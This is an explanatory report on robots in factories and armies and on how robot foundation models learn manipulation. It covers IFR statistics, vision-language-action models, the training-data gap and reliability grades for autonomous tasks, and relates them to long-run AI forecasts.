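# Robots in industry and war, and what they mean for long-run AI forecasts

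## Robots in factories and armies today, and why forecasters study them

A robot is a machine that does physical work under the control of a computer program, a remote human operator, or both. Factories have used robots for decades, mostly jointed arms that weld, paint and move parts. Warehouses and hospitals use wheeled robots to carry goods, households use small ones to clean floors, and armies use robots in the air, on land and on water for surveillance and attack. For most of those decades, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) had little to do with each other in practice, because factory jobs such as welding took almost no intelligence and AI programs such as chess players could run without a robot.

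People who forecast the long-run effects of AI now give robots a good deal of attention. Digital AI, which works only through software, can write, program and analyse, but it can't lay a pipe or load a gun. How much it changes economic growth or military power therefore depends partly on how many machines can do such physical work and how fast people can build more.

### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous robots

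The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an association of robot makers, national industry bodies and research institutes, publishes the most widely used count of the world's robots. IFR (2026) follows the international standards body ISO in defining an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This means a machine arm that can move in several directions and that its owner can reprogram for a new job.

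Most industrial robots are reprogrammable but not adaptable, because they follow a fixed script. A technician either guides the arm through the job with a teach pendant, a handheld control unit, and stores each position, or writes the program offline in a simulation and adjusts it on the factory floor. The arm then repeats those positions thousands of times a day. This works because engineers have arranged everything around the arm so that, for example, each car body arrives at the same spot, angle and moment. If a part is a few centimetres out of place, a scripted arm with no sensor to detect the error will miss it.

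A teleoperated robot needs no script because a person decides what it does. The operator watches through the robot's cameras and moves its limbs with a controller, from the next room or from much further away. This lets robots work in places where no one could script their actions in advance, but it saves little labour as long as each robot needs its own operator. Developers also use teleoperation to record examples that robots can later learn from.

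An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, all without a script or an operator. Autonomy comes in degrees, and one robot may plan its own route down a corridor but call for a human when a door won't open. Outsiders often can't tell whether a robot is acting autonomously, since a film of it folding a shirt looks much the same whether software or a hidden operator moves the hands. The distinction matters most for humanoids, which have a human-like torso and arms, on legs or wheels. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, suppliers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, and most current uses are specialised and "often require human teleoperation".

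Moving around and manipulating objects are also very different problems. A robot that moves around has to know where it is and avoid touching things. A robot that grasps, moves, inserts or assembles objects has to cope with weight, friction and parts that bend. Sales reflect the difference. IFR counted almost 250,000 professional service robots (robots that work outside industrial production) for 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics. The count comes from a sample of 238 suppliers, so it probably understates the market. A press photograph from IFR (2026) shows a typical division of labour, in which autonomous mobile robots carry pallets from a depot to a warehouse and trucks with human drivers take over from there. Another shows AI helping a robot arm pick loose parts out of a box, a job that most people wouldn't think requires intelligence.

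### Five million industrial robots

According to the 2026 edition of IFR's yearly *World Robotics* statistics, summarised in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 new robots during the year, a rise of 11%. The total grew by only about 410,000, so nearly 200,000 older robots must have dropped out of the count, and roughly a third of the new ones made up for them.

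China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of these, a slightly smaller share than in 2024. The United States came second with almost 38,500, overtaking Japan, where installations fell by 19%. China installed almost 60,000 more robots than in 2024, its previous record year. This accounted for about all of the global increase over the 542,000 installed in 2024, as installations in the rest of the world stayed flat at just under 250,000. According to IFR (2026), China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical applications, with robots as a main driver of growth.

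Forecasters like to express growth as the time a quantity takes to double. For continuous growth at a rate g, this doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. At 9% a year, the stock of industrial robots doubles in 0.693 / 0.09 = 7.7 years. IFR notes that the stock has more than doubled in the past seven years, so growth averaged a little over 10% a year and was slightly slower in 2025.

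Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in the number of robots over time. Reaching a billion robots, 200 times the present stock, would take between seven and eight doublings. That is about sixty years at the present pace, but less than eight if the stock doubled every year. Much of the disagreement over robots and AI is about which of these speeds, or what speed in between, to expect once robots become much more capable.

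IFR forecasts moderate growth, from 655,000 robot installations in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. A trade association has little reason to undersell its industry, so the forecast is decent evidence that robot makers don't see orders accelerating. It is weaker evidence about how many robots the industry could make, because it mostly describes demand for the kind of robot that factories already know how to use.

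### Robots per worker

Totals favour large countries, so IFR compares how heavily countries automate by dividing the number of robots by the number of manufacturing workers, a measure it calls robot density. The table below combines the installations with the densities in IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). All its figures come from the 2026 edition except those in the last column, which are calculated by simple division.

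| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | Workers per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 | 9 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 469 | 21 |
| Japan | 36,219 | 452 | 22 |
| United States | almost 38,500 | 323 | 31 |
| China | 354,000 | 193 | 52 |
| World | over 600,000 | 152 | 66 |

China buys more robots than all other countries combined but ranks 19th in robots per manufacturing worker, because its manufacturing workforce is enormous. Even South Korea, which has by far the highest density, has nine manufacturing workers for each robot. Density doesn't measure how much of the work robots do, since one welding arm may replace several people or none. Still, it's hard to conclude from these numbers that factories have nearly run out of things to automate.

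These comparisons hold only within one edition. Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) explains that robot density combines IFR's robot counts with employment figures from other bodies, such as national statistics offices, so a revision to either changes the result. For example, IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave China 470 robots per 10,000 workers and ranked it third in the world, ahead of Germany and Japan. A year later, IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gave it 166 and ranked it 22nd, even though China had installed 295,000 more robots rather than scrapping those it had.

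The density figure changed because the worker count did. When IFR published the 470 figure, its president put China's manufacturing workforce at around 37 million, according to Gadget's *China moves up global robot ranking*. The 2025 edition used updated data from China's statistics bureau, and its figures (about 2 million robots, at 166 per 10,000 workers) imply a workforce of around 120 million. The blogger ameliakmichael had argued from public data, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, that IFR counted too few Chinese workers and so overstated the country's density by nearly a factor of three, which is about the size of the correction. China still has far more robots than the United States in total, but the claim that it has more per worker relies on the old number.

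### Uncrewed systems in armies

Armies also use large numbers of robots, which they call uncrewed systems, meaning aircraft, vehicles and vessels with no person aboard. They don't publish counts like the IFR's, so we have to rely on production estimates. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that production of FPV ("first-person view") drones has grown from small workshops to over 2 million a year since the war in Ukraine began. That is more than three times the yearly number of new industrial robots, although a factory arm works for years and an attack drone often flies only once. A pilot steers an FPV drone by watching the picture from its camera, so these drones, like most uncrewed systems in service, are teleoperated. Some long-range attack drones are closer to the scripted factory arm, because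 they fly to coordinates that a crew entered before launch. The number of drones doesn't show how far autonomy is replacing pilots, in Ukraine or elsewhere.

### From software ability to physical output

These numbers matter to AI forecasts because digital AI can't turn directly into physical work. Denain and Rivière start by explaining that a developer can copy and deploy software almost instantly, but manufacturers have to build each robot from physical components. Four links connect a clever program to a changed economy or army.

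A robot can follow a script when car bodies always arrive in the same place, but it has to learn the work before it can operate on a building site, in a kitchen or in a trench, where conditions vary. All About Industries' *Five IFR Trends* reports that IFR expects robots to move away from purely rule-based logic and learn tasks for themselves, partly from simulated training data. Whether skill in language and programming carries over to skill with objects is an open question, and the answer matters a good deal for long-run AI forecasts.

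Robots must also be reliable. One that can do a task in a demonstration may still fail too often, or work too slowly, to be worth having. Scripted arms have set a high standard. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, humanoids that compete with them must match industrial requirements for cycle time (how long each repetition takes), energy use and maintenance cost, and meet standards for safety and durability. An army may accept a cheap drone that often misses, but would not accept one that often picks the wrong target.

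Current growth rates are easiest to measure in robot manufacturing, but they are also hardest to interpret there. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories produced about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, close to the IFR's count of installations, and that output doubles about every eight years. Humanoid output has been doubling far faster, but from a tiny base. They interpret the slow growth of arms as the mark of an established market. That growth has sped up before, when China's industrial expansion ended a long plateau in the 2010s. The eight-year doubling time therefore reflects factories' demand for scripted arms more than the number of robots the world could build if they became much more useful.

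Finally, firms and armies have to adopt the machines. A firm that buys a robot must also install it, connect it to its other equipment, train its staff and satisfy safety rules, and it will do so only if the benefits justify the costs. For humanoids, they mostly don't yet. IFR lists safety standards, training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case, especially in industry, among the obstacles to humanoids. Easier programming should lower some of these costs for robots in general. An army must also buy the machines, train people to use them and work out tactics that use their capabilities.

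A weak link limits what the others can deliver. Ten million robots that drop things would add little to output, and an excellent control program with no robots to run on would add even less. The links also affect one another, and optimists and sceptics disagree about what follows from this. Optimists expect digital AI to speed up every link by training control software, designing factories and running supply chains. They also expect robots to help make more robots, as robot arms already do on a small scale. Some forecasters think this could eventually lead to an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical output once robots and factories can reproduce themselves. Sceptics think experiments, construction, safety approval and ordinary business caution will keep taking as long as they do now. Denain and Rivière don't settle this disagreement, because they deliberately assume that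 human engineers, managers and workers run the scale-up, and leave the effect of robots building robots mostly for later analysis. Their estimates therefore describe the early stages better than later ones.

Forecasters often date their predictions from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. The physical lag is the time between AI being able to do most cognitive work and machines doing most physical work. If the lag is two years, factories and armies will change almost as soon as offices do. If it is thirty, there will be a long period in which cognitive work is cheap but physical labor is still scarce. Some authors define AGI more strictly and require physical work as well, so their AGI dates already include the lag. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 and a ten-year lag may therefore hold the same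 view as one who uses the stricter definition and expects AGI in 2040.

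## How robots learn to handle objects

A scripted arm can't handle objects that vary. To do so, a robot has to work out its movements from what its cameras show. Developers now mostly use a vision-language-action model (VLA) for this, a neural network that takes in images, text and readings from the robot's joints and outputs movements. A VLA is the usual kind of robot foundation model, a network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many robot tasks.

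VLAs grew out of language models. Google's RT-1, an early robot model, had 35 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For RT-2, which followed in July 2023, Google took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it to produce robot actions, so RT-2 had billions of parameters. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a Coca-Cola can near framed photos of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she had never appeared in the robot data. The model had learned her face and name from internet data, and the arm movement from recordings of robots. Most of the difficulties in this field come from how few such recordings exist.

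### From camera images to joint movements

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up that builds models for other firms' robots, has published one of the more detailed accounts of a recent VLA. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of about 5 billion parameters turns an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into movement.

1. Up to four cameras (one in front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear) supply the current view and a few frames from the preceding seconds. The robot adds the position of each of its joints.
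2. A text prompt states the whole task and the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". A person or a second network supplies the subtask. The prompt can also include subgoal images, which are pictures of what the cameras should see a few seconds later if all goes well. A separate image-generating model draws these and replaces them at least every four seconds.
3. A vision-language network with 4 billion parameters encodes all of this. Physical Intelligence started from Gemma 3, a Google model that could already relate pictures to words before it had any robot data.
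4. A smaller network, the action expert, produces a "chunk" of 50 future movement commands. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five passes until they form a plausible movement, a method called flow matching. The random start matters because there are often several good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators grasp a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that predicts the average will reach for the middle and miss both.
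5. A simple controller drives the motors towards the commanded positions. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new chunk based on fresh images.

Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk of 50 commands covers one second, and the network replans two or three times in that period. Computing each new chunk takes time, so the developers simulate delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, and the robot learns to move smoothly from one chunk to the next. If a cup slips, the robot can respond in well under a second.

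The network must learn to grip, pull and let go entirely from its training data, because engineers don't write any rules about cups or fridge doors in this loop.

### Pretraining, demonstrations and practice

Training starts with web data, which gives the vision-language network its knowledge of objects and words. Other companies have often done this part already. Developers then add recordings of physical work, mostly from teleoperation, that include the camera images and every joint position. The network learns to imitate the operator's movements through training that maximises the average of log π(a | o, C), where π is the probability that the network assigns to the movements a that the operator made, given the recent observations o and the prompt C.

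Developers usually fine-tune the model for a particular job by training it further on demonstrations of that job. The roboticist behind the "Robot Olympics", a set of household challenges for robots, told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*) that an operator performs the task hundreds of times and the developers train the model on those demonstrations. He had expected robots to need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but Physical Intelligence got robots to do both with cameras alone by adding more demonstrations.

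Imitation alone does little to make a robot better than its teachers. In reinforcement learning, the robot makes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Physical Intelligence introduced a model trained this way, π\*0.6, in November 2025. The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025) reported the company's claim that its newest model could double a robot's throughput.

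The π0.7 team then trained a single general model on recordings of those attempts, including failures. A model would normally learn to copy the bad examples, so the developers labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed close to that of the fastest recordings. To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry demonstrations and on the full set, each with and without labels. Performance kept rising with labels as worse data was added, but more data could make the robot worse without them.

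The general model matched specialist models that the company had trained separately for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. It did worse on all of these tasks when the researchers trained it without recordings of robots' own attempts. A developer that can collect many such recordings therefore has an advantage, which is one reason robot companies want to put their machines to work early.

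### Transfer to new robots and new tasks

A robot that needs hundreds of demonstrations for every job is still expensive to set up, so it matters more how well skills transfer to objects, places and tasks that weren't in the training data. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7's success rates often exceeded 90% on tasks it had trained on and ranged from 60 to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

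The researchers' best test of transfer was folding shirts. The company had collected its folding data on small, light, two-armed robots. The researchers then ran the model on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier, and for which they had no laundry data. The model folded the shirt in 80% of attempts, and ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators succeeded in 80.6%. The transfer is impressive, but the human success rate is a low standard for laundry. The teleoperators had an average of 375 hours of practice, but they had never folded shirts on this robot, which is awkward to steer.

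The robot needs help with longer tasks that are new to it. It fails when told only to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but a person can talk it through the steps, from picking up the potato to opening the drawer. The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train the network that supplies subtasks, without recording new arm movements, and the robot did about as well without a coach as with one.

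It is unclear how new these tasks were. Ai and colleagues concede that their data may include related skills under other labels, but argue that this matters little in practice if a user can just ask for the task. It matters somewhat for forecasting, because recombining known skills only works for jobs whose parts are already in the data.

Google DeepMind has published success rates for moving its models to unfamiliar robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) announced a family of models that includes a VLA for whole humanoids, a reasoning model that plans and supervises its work, and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. The smaller VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), success rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one new robot and from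 24.4% to 75.6% on another as the hours of data per task increased. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3% on the same robots. These percentages match fractions with denominators of 15 and 45, so each may come from a few dozen attempts or fewer. The improvement between versions is large enough to hold up despite such small samples, but a new robot that fails a quarter or half of the time isn't ready for work.

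### Half a million hours of human hands

Generalist, another American start-up, pretrains its models on recordings of people. Workers in homes, warehouses and factories wear cheap devices that record what their hands do, so the company doesn't need a robot for every worker. By April 2026, it had over 500,000 hours of these recordings. Its GEN-1 model then needed about one hour of robot data to learn each task. Generalist compared GEN-1 with the earlier GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

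| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the clearest evidence here that pretraining helps, because both figures are for the same model, with and without it. The further rise to 99% came with GEN-1, which had more data but also reinforcement learning, human guidance and other changes, so the table can't show how much the extra data contributed.

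Generalist also filmed long runs, including 200 boxes folded in a row and 1,800 blocks packed in a row. A robot that succeeds 200 times in a row probably has a true failure rate below 1.5%, by the statisticians' rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. That assumes the company didn't choose its best run. Generalist acknowledges that its success rate on other tasks fell short of 99%, and that some jobs would need a higher rate to be useful.

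Its next model needs even less instruction. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), a person demonstrates a task once, for 3 to 12 seconds, and the developers place the recording in the model's short-term memory without further training. Across ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or a zip, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. After very brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task, this rose to 83%. The tasks are short, and Generalist describes the skills learned from a single demonstration as more brittle than those learned through further training. Still, if this continues to improve, teaching a robot one more job could become cheap, and most of the cost would be in pretraining.

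### What the scaling studies measured

Language-model developers spent heavily on data and computing power partly because they could predict the returns. The error of a language model falls along a smooth curve as its training data grows. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reports a similar curve for robots. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, fine-tuned them on 16 sets of tasks and fitted the error to

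L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. With such a law, each doubling of data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, to take a round number, a doubling would cut the error by about 7%, and halving it would take a thousand times as much data.

The error L measures how far the model's predicted next movement is from the one a person made, not whether the shirt gets folded. A model whose predictions are slightly wrong throughout may still complete the job, while one that errs only at the moment of grasping will fail. Generalist also tested its models on robots, using evaluators who didn't know which model they were judging, and models with more pretraining succeeded more often. But the formula describes only prediction error, so a factory can't use it to work out how much data would raise a task's success rate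 from 95% to 99.9%.

Generalist found that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than quantity, and that its smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, stopped improving when given more data. Ai and colleagues similarly found that removing the most diverse 20% of their data hurt π0.7's performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

These companies all test their own models on their own robots, with data they keep private. An outsider who wanted to check Generalist's curve would first have to collect a comparable dataset. Checking finished models is easier but still laborious, since somebody has to put every object back after each attempt. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that RoboArena, a community service, has volunteers compare robot models in pairs and ranks the models the way chess players are ranked. The ranking shows which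 models perform better than others, but not how likely a robot is to finish a given job. RoboArena has also had trouble with gaming. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to judge and then often left assigned comparisons unfinished.

Outside testing may become more common. *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*, from Understanding Robots, reports that Generalist and Physical Intelligence both opened waiting lists on 13 October 2026 for paid access to their best models over the internet. Customers who get access can measure success rates on their own robots. This matters because a task that looks solved in a demonstration may fail in deployment, as Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works*.

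### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known argument that robots will take a long time to learn to handle objects comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

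A rough calculation supports the scale of his 100,000-year figure. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would read 131 million words a year, or about 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is in the range of what developers now use. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg reached the same figure from text alone, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

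The target equals 876 million hours. Many robots can work at once, so the time needed depends on how many there are. The table shows how long various fleets and data operations would take to reach it, by simple division.

| Who collects | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| 1 robot, day and night | 100,000 years |
| 7,000 robots (a year's humanoid sales), day and night | 14 years |
| 100,000 robots, eight hours a day | 3 years |
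| 100,000 robots, day and night | 1 year |
| 5 million robots (all industrial robots), day and night | 1 week |
| Generalist at 10,000 hours a week | about 1,700 years |

The row for industrial robots shows that hours alone are a poor measure of useful training data. These arms already work around the clock, but a million hours of the same weld would teach a general-purpose robot very little. Goldberg makes this point himself, and also notes that factories save hardly any of the data.

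Teleoperation could close the gap only at great expense, because each hour of an operator's work yields one hour of data. At 2,000 working hours a year, the target would take 438,000 people a year. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages alone would come to $17.5 billion, about thirty times what Physical Intelligence raised in November 2025. A start-up couldn't pay this, though a government or a very large technology company could.

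The "one year" in Goldberg's comparison was soon out of date. Three months after his article, Generalist reported 270,000 hours of data, or 31 years, and declared that data no longer limited robotics. By Goldberg's measure, Generalist was still short by a factor of more than 3,000. In April 2026, with 500,000 hours (57 years), it was short by a factor of about 1,750, or eleven more doublings. Others are collecting data too. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a paper on Xiaomi's robot model whose title gives a figure of over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings.

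It is debatable whether Generalist's hours belong in the comparison, because Goldberg asks for video combined with robot motion commands, and the company's recordings show human hands. But if those recordings let a robot learn a job from one hour of its own data, as the GEN-1 results suggest for simple jobs, they can substitute for much of the robot data he wanted.

### Data without teleoperation

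A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, and training them in simulation works well for walking, flying and even backflips. Goldberg argues that it fails for manipulation because gripping depends on friction, tiny deformations and exactly where surfaces touch, all of which are hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

An experiment with GEN-1.5 suggests a more modest use for simulation. Generalist recorded a demonstration entirely in simulation and gave it to the model as its only example. A real robot then performed the task, although the model's pretraining included no simulated data. The demonstration only had to show what to do, because the model had already learned about contact and friction from real recordings. Simulation is therefore an easy way to give instructions, but it doesn't replace real data.

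Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which would cover a third of the gap if robots could use all of it. But flat images don't reveal precise finger movements in three dimensions, and he doesn't expect anyone to solve this soon. Wearable devices avoid the problem by recording the movement directly. Ordinary human video also seems to help a little. NVIDIA, the chip maker, found that its humanoid model GR00T N1.5 improved when trained on human videos alongside robot data, and Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that as models grow, they start to transfer what they learn from human video to robots.

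Video-prediction models can also supply training data, because they can generate realistic videos of a robot doing things, such as pouring water, that nobody performed. NVIDIA generated 50 such examples for each of eight actions that GR00T N1.5 hadn't learned. After training on these, the robot could press a button 90% of the time but move a computer mouse only 15% of the time, with an average of 47% across the eight actions. Better generators should help, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes some of them as beginning to learn how the physical world works. But generated videos, like simulations, can look right and still get the forces wrong. The subgoal images in π0.7 are a safer use of the same technology, since they only indicate where things should end up, and a network that learned from real robots produces the movements.

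Goldberg proposes that robots collect data while doing paid work. Engineers would combine learned models with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning explicit geometry, physics and motion planning, to make a robot reliable enough for customers to pay for it. Its daily work would then provide data for improving it and teaching it related jobs. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million packages, and used it to develop robots that stack packages. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, as his opponents do in theirs. At Ambi's average pace, closing the data gap would take 18,000 years, so his plan depends on enormously larger fleets doing more varied work.

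General models may speed this up by making more kinds of work profitable. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which developers upload their own data and get back a model adapted to their robots. The company could also learn from what these customers discover. Physical Intelligence quotes a warehouse-packing customer that saw clear gains in speed and reliability with each generation from π0 to π0.6, though companies tend to quote satisfied customers.

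### Whether robots need as much data as chatbots

The data gap matters only if robots need roughly as much data as language models do. Goldberg thinks they may need more, because physical skill is more complex than language. There are several reasons to doubt that his figure is the right target.

Hours are a poor unit for comparing robot data with text. An hour of reading covers about 15,000 words. An hour on a robot that takes 50 commands a second produces 180,000 movement steps, along with images from several cameras. Most of these steps are nearly identical to the ones before, so the robot's hour isn't twelve times as informative, but nobody has a reliable way to convert between the two.

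The comparison also takes today's largest language models as the standard. GPT-3, the 2020 model that first handled a wide range of language tasks without special training for each, was trained on 300 billion tokens (pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token and the same reading speed, reading them would take 1,700 years. Generalist's dataset is 30 times smaller than that, rather than 1,750 times. If a robot with GPT-3's breadth would be useful, the gap is much smaller than Goldberg's headline suggests.

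Robots also start with some knowledge, because a VLA inherits what its vision-language network learned from the web, but this helps only up to a point. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, found that general models controlling a robot arm directly did far worse than pretrained VLAs. When a general model supervised a VLA, the pair usually did worse than the VLA alone, although the strongest supervisors helped with tasks the VLA couldn't do alone. So digital AI already helps somewhat with planning and spotting mistakes, but being good at language and programming has not yet made models good at handling objects.

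People learn to use their hands in a few years, which shows that learning to handle objects doesn't physically require 100,000 years of experience. But people start with brains and hands shaped by evolution, and no one knows how much recorded data a robot would need to make up for lacking that head start.

The robot results support Goldberg's critics on simple tasks, where robots can now improve substantially with only minutes or hours of new data. They are much weaker evidence about the trades he considers safe from robots, such as plumbing and electrical work. Nearly all the successes above involve objects that fit on a table, and Google DeepMind still lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in training among the known weaknesses of its July 2026 on-device model.

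## What autonomous robots can do reliably

A robot's skill becomes useful when it works nearly every time, for hours on end, even when the objects or surroundings change. A laundry, for example, could not rely on a robot that fails to fold one shirt in five. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain published a survey for Epoch AI of how well autonomous robots met these standards.

### Fourteen tasks in five grades

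The assessment covers 14 tasks, chosen because they are economically important, use skills that would be useful elsewhere, and have enough evidence to judge. For each task, the best autonomous robot found, of any shape, was judged on its success rate, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places. Each task then received one of five grades.

| Grade | What robots have shown | Tasks |
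|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required skills, fairly reliably, in controlled settings | Handling packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
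| Pilot deployment | Real work within a limited area or scope | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial work of proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks (carrying a person, delivering food and moving underwater) reached at least the pilot grade, compared with only one of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects.

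Much of the evidence for these grades comes from companies' own videos and claims, supplemented by interviews with roboticists. Some of it is indirect. For example, Rivière and Denain found no published reliability figures for underwater robots, so they inferred a rate well above 99% from years of commercial use. The grades also depend on how broad each task is. "Basic laundry" includes shirts, trousers and sweaters, so it gets a lower grade than towels alone would.

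### Warehouse picking, towels, keys and furniture

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, picks items from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It adjusts its grip to handle both a book and a bag of sweets, and works at close to human speed. When it can't handle an item, it calls a person. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, another warehouse robot, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people, after an employee brings it to the right spot. Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put the reliability of such deployments above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. The warehouse setting contributes greatly to this reliability, since Vulcan works in a zone without people and its arm has a very limited range of movement.

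Towels are harder because they have no fixed shape. Dyna Robotics, an American start-up, ran its DYNA-1 model for 24 hours without human help, and the robot folded over 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate, or about five failures. The company put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's. At one napkin every 102 seconds, that implies a person would take about a minute per napkin, so either the fold was elaborate or the comparison was generous to the robot. In commercial use, Dyna's system folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check, which means about 2,000 failed.

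Separating the cloth is part of the difficulty. Robotics and Automation News (2025) explains that the robot has to recover when it pulls up several napkins at once. Heise online's *Dyna-robot folds laundry by itself* reports from a trade fair in January 2026 that Dyna's robot often needed up to five tries to catch a corner when it reached into a laundry basket. Repeated tries can make an imperfect skill produce a reliable result. If each try succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The robot can keep trying because a missed corner delays it by only a few seconds.

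Many household tasks leave less room for error. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes fine-tuning the company's π0.6 model for those household challenges, using under nine hours of data for most of them. The robot completed the hardest challenge in three of the five categories: going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. Across all the tasks it tried, it averaged a 52% success rate and 72% progress. An ordinary vision-language model, fine-tuned without robot pretraining, completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. The company treated the exercise as a side project and skipped the reinforcement learning it uses to make robots more reliable, so it could have done better than 52%.

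The robot's success with the key was also narrow. It took about five times as long as a person, and it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which Rivière and Denain take as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks. Robots show the same weakness on other precise tasks. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% on a messier version, even with 3,000.

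To assemble furniture, a robot must handle varied parts precisely, use tools and follow a long plan. Epoch's test requires it to build an item such as an IKEA dressing table, without having trained on that item, in at most four times as long as a person needs. In the closest attempt, at the University of California, Berkeley, a robot held wooden planks in position while a person drove in all the screws. The robot handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles to make it easier to grip.

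### What a 1% failure rate costs

Small differences between success rates above 90% become large over a task with many steps. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is pⁿ. For a task with 20 steps, that chance is 36% if each step succeeds 95% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and 98% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

Repetition has a similar effect. A factory station that runs one cycle a minute runs 480 in an eight-hour shift. The table shows how often it would stop at different success rates, and how much of a worker's time the stops would take, assuming each takes five minutes to clear.

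| Success per step or cycle | Chance that 20 steps all succeed | Stops per 480 cycles | Worker's time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 24 | 2 hours |
| 99% | 82% | 4.8 | 24 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.48 (one in two shifts) | 2.4 minutes |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.05 (one in 21 shifts) | 15 seconds |

At 95% reliability, one worker could tend at most four stations. The limit rises to 20 at 99% and 200 at 99.9%, though in practice some stops would coincide. The interview estimate for warehouse robots, "over 99%, possibly 99.9%", therefore covers a tenfold range in the human labour they need. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. That is excellent for flexible cables, but it still means a stop every hour and 40 minutes if only a worker can fix the error.

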